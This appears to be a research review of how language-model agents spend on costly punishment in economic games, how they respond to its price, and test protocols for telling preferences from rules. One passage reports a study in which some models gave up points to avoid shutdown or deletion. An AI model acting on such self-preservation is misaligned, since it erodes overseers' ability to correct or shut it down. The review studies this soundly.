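| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
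| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

Only the largest model clearly aimed its punishment at low contributors. Three of the smaller models showed antisocial punishment, though Teo notes that the pattern was unstable. It reversed in the 7-billion-parameter model, where generous members received less punishment than others in the first round but more over the whole game.

Even the strongest correlation in the last column accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in punishment, and Teo concludes that the agents did not retaliate. But the punishment instructions printed in his appendix give the agent only the current round's contributions and the terms of punishment, and nothing about earlier rounds or tokens it lost to punishment. If the agents received nothing else, they could not have known that they had been punished. The printed instructions also do not explain what the shared pot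 is for, which might be why most of the models did not single out free riders.

Teo also changed the name of the punishment while keeping its terms the same. Agents could assign "punishment points", "deduction points", "fees" or just "points". The name affected contributions, but no name consistently raised or lowered them across model sizes. Final contributions in the 14-billion-parameter model ranged from 5.92 tokens with "points" to 10.70 with "punishment points". The 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.03 with "fees", more than it did without punishment.

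Teo infers that contributions fell because of the economic cost of punishment, not the associations of the word. His experiment cannot establish this, because the cost was the same under all four names. Changing the name moved contributions by up to 4.8 tokens, about twice the largest effect of introducing punishment. Tests of these models at several prices should therefore repeat each price with several wordings, because the effect of a change in wording could otherwise be mistaken for a response to price.

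Teo wants other researchers to replicate the finding about whom the agents punished, because it changed with model size and wording. He also warns that the program that read the agents' answers sometimes recorded a zero when it could not find a number, so the agents probably punished more than the results show. He thinks this hardly affects the two measures in the table, but if the program lost half of the answers at random, the extra punishment per token contributed would look half as large as it was, and the correlation would also move towards zero. He adds that a single family of models may not be representative of others.

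### Tests from 2026

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026), a larger benchmark, also found that punishment fails to produce cooperation among language models. The typical model used punishment in 97 per cent of its runs and spent 2.5 points per agent per round on it. Across 11 models, contributions tended to fall further in those that spent more on punishment (rank correlation −0.84). This could be because punishment discourages contributions, or because falling contributions give agents more to punish.

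Two of the 11 models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never bought punishment. Qwen-2.5-7B also rarely punished in Zhou and colleagues' game, so Alibaba's smaller models may be reluctant to punish. A model that never punishes might have a very low cut-off price, or might refuse at any price. A researcher could find out which by making punishment nearly free, since only a model with a cut-off price would then punish.

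The experiments described so far use tokens or dollars that matter only inside a short game. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) comes closer to making an agent give up something it is working for. Its 18 agents trade in a simulated marketplace for 200 rounds. In one version, they can give up 1 unit of their own utility, the simulation's measure of how well they are doing, to take 3 from another agent. The target does not learn who punished it, but all the agents are told that a punishment took place. An agent might therefore punish to deter cheating as well as to hurt the cheater.

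Another version replaces these sanctions with a court. Filing a complaint costs 1 unit, and a guilty defendant pays 5, of which the victim receives 3. A victim who wins is therefore 2 units better off, while a false complaint costs 3 units in total, including a fine. If q is the chance of winning, complaining pays when

2q − 3(1 − q) > 0,

that is, when q is above 0.6. A victim with a strong case has a negative price of punishment, since she earns money by punishing. An agent that responds to price should use the court far more readily than the sanctions. The simulation tests each mechanism in a separate market, however, so no agent has to choose between them.

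Three searches of the preprint server arXiv looked for work on costly punishment and its price, third-party punishment at varied cost, and 2026 work on public goods games with punishment. They did not cover the wider web or the news. They found no study that measured how much punishment language models buy at a price of 1 or more, and none that let an agent choose how much to punish at several prices and reported its choices. They also found no test of how a model released in 2026 responds to the price, and none in which punishing set back a task the agent was doing for someone.

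The table compares the two studies that varied the price with the two fixed-price studies whose agents could choose an amount.

| Study | Game | Models | Price | Could the amount vary? | Response to price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Outraged AI* | Observer punishes a player who divides money | GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 0 to 0.60 | No | o3-mini and R1 cut back; V3 hardly did; GPT-3.5 often punished more at higher cost |
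| Zhou and colleagues | Observer punishes a player who divides money | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 to 0.67 | No | GPT models partly; LLaMA-3 weakly; V3 hardly; Qwen punished little at any price |
| Teo | Public goods game in fixed groups | Qwen 2.5 in six sizes | 0.33 | Yes, 0 to 10 points per member | Not tested |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Public goods game with a choice of group | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, o1-mini, o1-preview, o3-mini | 0.33, and 1 in side tests of two models | Yes | Not measured; side tests report contributions |

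## Telling a preference from a fixed rule or a grievance without limit

DeepSeek-V3 punished almost every unfair split in *Outraged AI*, whatever it had to pay. An argument from a flat demand curve like this to a motive would run as follows:

1. An agent that weighs punishment against its cost punishes less as the price rises.
2. This agent punishes as much at every price in the experiment.
3. So it does not weigh the cost. It either follows a fixed rule, such as "punish every unequal split", or has an unbounded grievance, meaning a wish to harm a particular target that no price would stop.

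### Where the argument fails

An agent with an ordinary preference cuts back on punishment only once the price is high enough, and the highest price in *Outraged AI* was 0.6. A player who cares only about money can also punish equally at every price if punishing is an investment, as it could be in Nikiforakis and Normann's fixed groups.

The argument also assumes that punishing had a real price for the agent. If losing points doesn't matter to a language model, the real price is zero in every round, whatever price the experimenter sets, and the flat curve only repeats a measurement of how much the model punishes at that one price.

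Some models do not seem to respond to the payoffs. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* gave 12 models the responder's role in an ultimatum game over 100 points, with a fixed schedule of offers from 10 to 50. In one version, rejecting an offer earned the responder 40 points instead of nothing. Qwen3-8B still accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40 by refusing. This shows only that the model did not respond to the situation, not that it followed a fairness rule or had a strong feeling.

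An agent that punishes less as the price rises may still be following a fixed rule, because the rule can include a cost limit. For example, an agent might punish unfair splits unless doing so would cost more than half its points. If it has 10 points and can remove all 20 of an offender's points, it stops once the cost passes 5, which looks like a cut-off price of 0.25 per point removed. With 40 points, it would stop once the cost passed 20, a price of 1. An experimenter can therefore detect this rule by changing the agent's budget while keeping the price the same.

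Qwen3-32B may have been using a remembered threshold in the benchmark, though it had no clear threshold in the ordinary ultimatum game. When refusing earned it 40 points, it rejected offers of 10 to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points. It switched near a third of the pie, the share below which people conventionally reject offers, instead of at 40, where the payoffs put the threshold. Only one of the 12 models, a small version of DeepSeek's R1, switched at the right point, rejecting offers up to 37 and accepting 40 or more. All 12 were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so larger models may do better.

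### Three agents with the same curve

In an invented example, a divider keeps 20 of 30 points, and an agent with 250 points can pay to wipe out those 20. The divider also cheated the agent in an earlier game. Three agents punish him in 95 per cent of rounds at every price from 0 to 0.6, and fail to in the rest only by mistake. One has a strong preference for punishing unfairness, one follows a rule triggered by the words "unequal split", and one has a grievance against this divider.

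| Condition | Strong preference | Fixed rule | Unbounded grievance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 0 to 0.6 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Price 2 (cost 40) | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| Price 10 (cost 200) | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Agent pays 12, but the divider keeps his 20 | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Same offence, described as overcharging for shared work | 95% | 20% | 95% |
| A stranger makes the same unequal split | 95% | 95% | 5% |
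| The old offender splits equally | 5% | 5% | 95% |

The last four conditions all use a cost of 12 points, a price that made no difference to any of the agents before.

Raising the price identifies the agent with a strong preference, but the rule-follower and the agent with a grievance have the same demand curve up to a price of 10. Making the punishment ineffective separates them, because the rule-follower still pays for it, much as some people refuse offers in the impunity game. Changing the target also separates them, because the rule-follower punishes anyone for the same act, while the agent with a grievance punishes a particular person.

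Real agents will be harder to classify. A broader rule, such as "punish anyone who takes more than their share", would pass the rewording test, and adding "if it will hurt them" would let it pass the zero-impact test too. With enough conditions, including one about cost, a rule produces the same choices as a preference. Which of the two an agent had would then make little difference to anyone dealing with it.

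### Looking for a limit without raising the stakes

Punishing at a price of 10 does not prove that a grievance has no limit, because the limit could be 11. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models against four axioms of rational choice. One of them, continuity, rules out lexicographic preferences, which rank options as a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and only then by the second. An unbounded grievance is, more exactly, a lexicographic preference in which harming the target comes first and money only breaks ties.

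Continuity suggests a cheap test. Offer the agent a choice between punishing the divider for certain at a cost of 12 points and a free gamble that punishes him with a probability of 99 per cent. If punishing him is worth V points to the agent, paying gives V − 12 and the gamble gives 0.99V on average, so paying is better only if

V > 12 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1,200.

Since the punishment removes 20 points, an agent that pays behaves as if its cut-off price were above 60, though it has spent only 12 points. An agent with an unbounded grievance would pay however close to certain the gamble became. The test assumes that the agent handles probabilities sensibly. People often overvalue certainty, and a model trained on human writing may do the same, so the result needs checking against a gamble unrelated to punishment.

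### A test protocol

An experiment that could tell the three agents apart would need most of the following features.

1. The experimenter fixes the offence, then draws the price at random from a range well past 1, for example 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1, 2, 4 and 10.
2. The agent chooses how much to remove, from 0 to 20 tokens. All-or-nothing punishment hides an agent that would cut back from 20 tokens to 5. A budget of 250 tokens covers the full amount even at a price of 10.
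3. Cost and impact vary separately, so that a price of 1 sometimes means paying 1 to remove 1 and sometimes paying 3 to remove 3. Some rounds have no impact.
4. In some rounds the currency changes scale. The agent learns that 100 credits equal one token, and every sum is multiplied by 100. If it now buys a different amount in real terms, it is reacting to the size of the numbers.
5. Several wordings describe the same offence and the same punishment, and the options appear in both orders. The example of how to format an answer shows punishment half the time and acceptance the other half. Nobody asks the agent about its feelings before it decides, since that weakened the response to cost in *Outraged AI*.
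6. The agent also answers questions about who would end up with what, and has chances to spend tokens on something plainly worthless. If it buys the worthless thing at every price, tokens are not a cost to it.
7. Each combination runs many times, each time in a new conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.

In the benchmark of 12 models, swapping the order of two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, although the words and payoffs stayed the same.

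The agent may still not care about tokens, so a better experiment would make punishment use up something it needs for its work. Say a user asks an agent to write a market report and gives it 100 database searches. Another (simulated) agent sells it false data, and it can give up some of its searches to cut that agent's access. The experimenter can then measure the sacrifice by how much worse the report becomes. But a worse report harms the user, so an agent that stops punishing may be protecting the user's interests. That is a good reason to stop, but it differs from deciding that punishment takes too much from the agent itself. Running the task both with and without a user who depends on the result would help to separate the two motives.

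### Reporting the curve

The main graph should show how many tokens the target loses at each price for each model, alongside the share of rounds with any punishment. If an agent still punishes at the highest price, the report should give its cut-off as "above 10", not "none".

An estimate of how often an agent punishes is uncertain because results vary between runs of the same prompt and because the prompt's wording can change the rate. If an agent punishes in 95 of 100 identical runs, its true rate for that prompt probably lies between about 89 and 98 per cent. More runs narrow this range but don't show how the rate would change with another wording. If wording matters a lot, 20 runs of each of ten wordings are closer to ten observations than to 200, and the margin of error should be calculated on that basis.

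A demand curve may not be flat even if its slope is not statistically significant, as the case of Carpenter's principled cooperators showed. The benchmark of 12 models used a stricter method, an equivalence test, for a similar problem. The experimenter decides in advance which differences are too small to matter, and claims a match only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies inside that margin. Demand for punishment might be called flat if the interval for its elasticity lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1. An estimate of −0.03 with an interval from −0.08 to 0.02 would pass, but the same estimate with an interval from −0.6 to 0.54 would fail because the experiment was too small to establish whether demand was flat.

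Punishment rates close to 100 per cent can also hide a response to price, as they may have done in *Outraged AI*. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, describe a way around this for open-weight models, whose inner workings researchers can inspect. The model answers with a single label, such as A or B, and the researchers read the score it gives each label. The probabilities follow from the scores:

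ln(probability of A ÷ probability of B) = (score of A − score of B) ÷ temperature,

where temperature is a setting that controls how random the answers are. If a model's punishment rate falls from 99.7 to 95 per cent as the price rises, the left-hand side falls from 5.8 to 2.9, so the gap between the scores has halved. The drawback is that a model answering with one label cannot reason first, and reasoning may change how it treats cost. For closed models, researchers have to estimate the gap from repeated answers.

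Habits can also distort the curve. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates an agent's preferences together with other influences on its choices, including a tendency to repeat earlier actions, a failure to plan ahead and occasional random choices. If the estimate leaves out these influences, their effects can look like preferences. For example, an agent that punished once and then kept repeating that choice would appear indifferent to price.

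### Are the choices consistent?

Asking how much an agent values punishment makes sense only if its choices are consistent. Economists check this with revealed-preference tests, which look for contradictions between choices made under different budgets.

Suppose an agent has 12 tokens and can remove tokens from a free rider at a price of 0.5 each. It removes 4 and keeps 10. It could have removed 8 and still kept more than 4, so it seems to prefer keeping 10 and removing 4 to keeping 4 and removing 8. Later it has 20 tokens and the price is 2. It removes 8 and keeps 4, although it could have removed 4 and kept 12. No stable preference explains both choices.

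The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, forbids such contradictions, including those that run through several choices. As Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*, GARP is useful because of a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. A set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function, a formula scoring how much the agent likes each outcome, would produce all of them. The test uses only the model's own choices and doesn't require correct answers to compare them with.

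The critical cost efficiency index is a common measure of how inconsistent choices are. It is the largest fraction to which every budget can be shrunk without leaving a contradiction, so perfectly consistent choices score 1. In the example, "keep 10, remove 4" would cost 18 tokens out of the second budget of 20. The contradiction disappears once that budget falls below 18, because the agent could no longer afford that option, so the index is 0.9. Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if an option costs exactly the whole budget, and proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this when the agent always spends its whole budget and treats each choice separately.

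But all three agents in the table could satisfy GARP. If free to choose the amount, the rule-follower might remove 20 tokens at every price, and the aggrieved agent might spend everything it had on punishment. Neither pattern is inconsistent. Andrews points out that consistency doesn't limit an agent's aims, so a consistent agent can still have terrible ones. GARP can detect an agent that punishes at random, misreads the payoffs or buys more punishment because it costs more, as GPT-3.5 seemed to in *Outraged AI*.

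Experiments can raise the lower bound on the price at which an agent would stop punishing, but they can never show that its grievance is without limit. Afriat's theorem also implies that any finite set of consistent choices can be explained by a utility function with a cut-off price. For example, if an agent spent its whole budget on punishment at every price up to 10, its choices would fit a utility function that gives 1 point for each token removed and 0.01 for each token kept. An agent with that utility would stop punishing once the price rose above 100.

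### How language models do on these tests

An early study, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), had GPT-3.5 divide budgets in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. Andrews reports that its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in each, higher than people's in comparable experiments. He adds that each task had only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, which leaves few chances for inconsistent choices.

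Researchers can check how hard a test is to pass by seeing how someone choosing at random would do. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces this idea to the economists Gary Becker (1962) and Stephen Bronars (1987). If random choices on the same budgets often pass, a pass means little.

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) compared the consistency of 39 models' choices with that of simulated random choosers. Each model answered five moral questions 161 times, for example whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each time it had to pick from 100 combinations of answers that met a constraint, so agreeing more with one statement came at the "price" of agreeing less with others. Seven models were more consistent than 95 per cent of the random choosers. Chance alone would produce about two, so some of the consistency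 is probably real, but the other 32 models did not pass.

In the most recent of these tests, Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models almost never preferred an option that was worse in every respect, ranked the options consistently and responded smoothly to gradual changes. They did less well when only the presentation changed. Moving an option to another position could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the other two. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, changing visibly only where the model was nearly indifferent.

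The agent is nearly indifferent between punishing and not punishing at its cut-off price, so the wording may sway its choice there. An experimenter who uses a single wording may therefore get the general shape of the curve right and the cut-off wrong.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), revealed-preference results for language models are sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a role, such as "biotechnology expert", made its choices considerably less consistent. That matters for *Outraged AI* because each agent played a described person. None of these tests let a model punish anyone, so a good score on them does not show that a model would punish consistently.

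### The penalty at which a model gives up its goal

Another group of studies looks for something very close to a cut-off price. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told nine models to maximize their points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, each worth that many points. They also told the models that choosing 3 would bring "a momentary feeling of pain" with an intensity from 1 to 10. Each model faced every intensity 50 times.

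Keeling and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve for the probability of choosing 3 at each intensity. The switch point is the intensity at which this probability is one half, which equals −β₀ ÷ β₁, where β₀ is the intercept and β₁ the slope. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ chose 3 when the pain was mild and mostly switched once it passed a certain level. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every intensity.

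The last two flat lines are easier to interpret than most because the study included a control. With no pain attached, each of the nine models chose 3 in all 50 runs. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 therefore understood the game and could pursue points. But the mildest pain intensity tested was 1, so a model that would switch at a lower intensity would look the same as one that refused to accept any pain.

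The same calculation works for punishment, with price in place of pain. In the table, the agent with a strong preference punishes 60 per cent of the time at a price of 2 and 5 per cent at 10. Calculated with the logarithm of the price, its cut-off is about 2.4. The other two agents have no cut-off within the tested range.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain with consequences that might matter to an AI system, such as losing computing power, shutdown, deletion and human oversight. They also tried free time as a reward. They tested eight models on six consequences, 48 combinations in all.

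In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, the model's choices changed significantly with the severity of the consequence. Mikaelson and colleagues count 15 combinations with a switch point inside the tested range of 0 to 10, although their table appears to show 16. They found no meaningful trade-off in 26. Claude 4.1 Opus kept choosing the most points under nearly every threat but stopped doing so at the slightest risk of deletion, while GPT-4o responded to all six consequences.

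Some switch points lie outside the tested range. GPT-5's switch point for shutdown was 12.3 on a scale that ends at 10, so it comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the data. A cut-off price calculated this way would be equally speculative.

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoided shutdown only because it would stop them earning points later. They repeated the game with a sentence saying that this was the final round, which removes that reason, and the results did not fit a purely strategic explanation. Adding the same sentence to a punishment experiment would help rule out punishment meant to bring gains in later rounds.

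*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) uses the 50 per cent point to find how much money a model must be offered before it accepts an inconvenience on a user's behalf. For pain at half of the user's tolerance, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude models began to accept rewards of 1 to 5 euros, while GPT-4o began at almost 150. Mixtral refused every amount for pain, but tended to accept any amount for waiting another hour for a food delivery. A model can thus ignore the size of a reward by refusing in one setting and accepting in another, so a flat curve for punishment doesn't necessarily show how it responds to cost elsewhere.

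All these models were answering questions about imagined consequences. The switch points are useful because they show where the answers change, but they don't show that a model would give up anything it was really working towards.

### Should an agent's punishment respond to price?

An agent that stops punishing when it becomes too expensive limits what its owner can lose. If its cut-off price is 1 and it never removes more than 20 tokens for one offence, no offence can cost the owner more than 20. A rule-follower is more predictable in that everyone knows it will punish, but its owner's cost depends on how expensive other people make punishment.

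Possible mistakes are another reason for restraint. An agent may misjudge who cheated, or punish someone who was punishing an earlier offence. Suppose two agents treat each other's punishment as a new offence, and each responds by removing 10 of the other's tokens at a cost of 5. Each loses 15 tokens a round, so a budget of 100 runs out in the seventh round. Agents following a rule with no limit would keep punishing until then, while agents with a cut-off might stop sooner if they counted likely retaliation as part of the price.

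One argument for punishing at any cost is that an offender can exploit a known limit. Suppose cheating gains him 12 tokens, and the agent would pay 10 tokens to take 20 from him but gives up if the cost goes above 15. The offender can raise that cost by 4 for every token he spends, for example on hiding his money. He spends 2 tokens, the cost rises to 18 and the agent doesn't punish him, which leaves him 10 tokens ahead. If the agent punished at any cost, he would lose 20 tokens, more than he gained, so he would do better not to cheat. The agent would then pay nothing, because it would never have to punish him. Yamagishi and colleagues' account of anger as a commitment device rests on a similar idea.

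However, an agent doesn't need to be willing to pay without limit to deter the offender in this way. The offender will not spend more than the 12 tokens he stands to gain, so he can raise the agent's cost by at most 48 tokens, from 10 to 58. An agent known to pay up to 58 tokens would deter him as well as one with no limit. A limit fails only if the offender can raise the cost almost for free, and then the agent's owner would have to decide whether deterring him was worth a potentially unlimited cost.

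Deterrence also depends on offenders knowing what the agent will do and changing their behaviour in response. Language models have so far shown little sign of this. In the benchmark of 12 models, the option to punish lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared, by as much as 53 per cent of what each agent could contribute. A fixed willingness to pay for punishment is wasted in groups like these, because punishing does not make anyone cooperate.

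For an agent that spends someone else's money, a high but finite limit therefore seems better than none. Its owner could set the limit according to how much others gain from cheating and how easily they can make punishment expensive. Training may be able to instill such a limit, since Buchanan and Foster taught an open model to closely match chosen levels of risk tolerance. They did not try this for punishment. The protocol above could test whether a trained limit holds up under unfamiliar wording.
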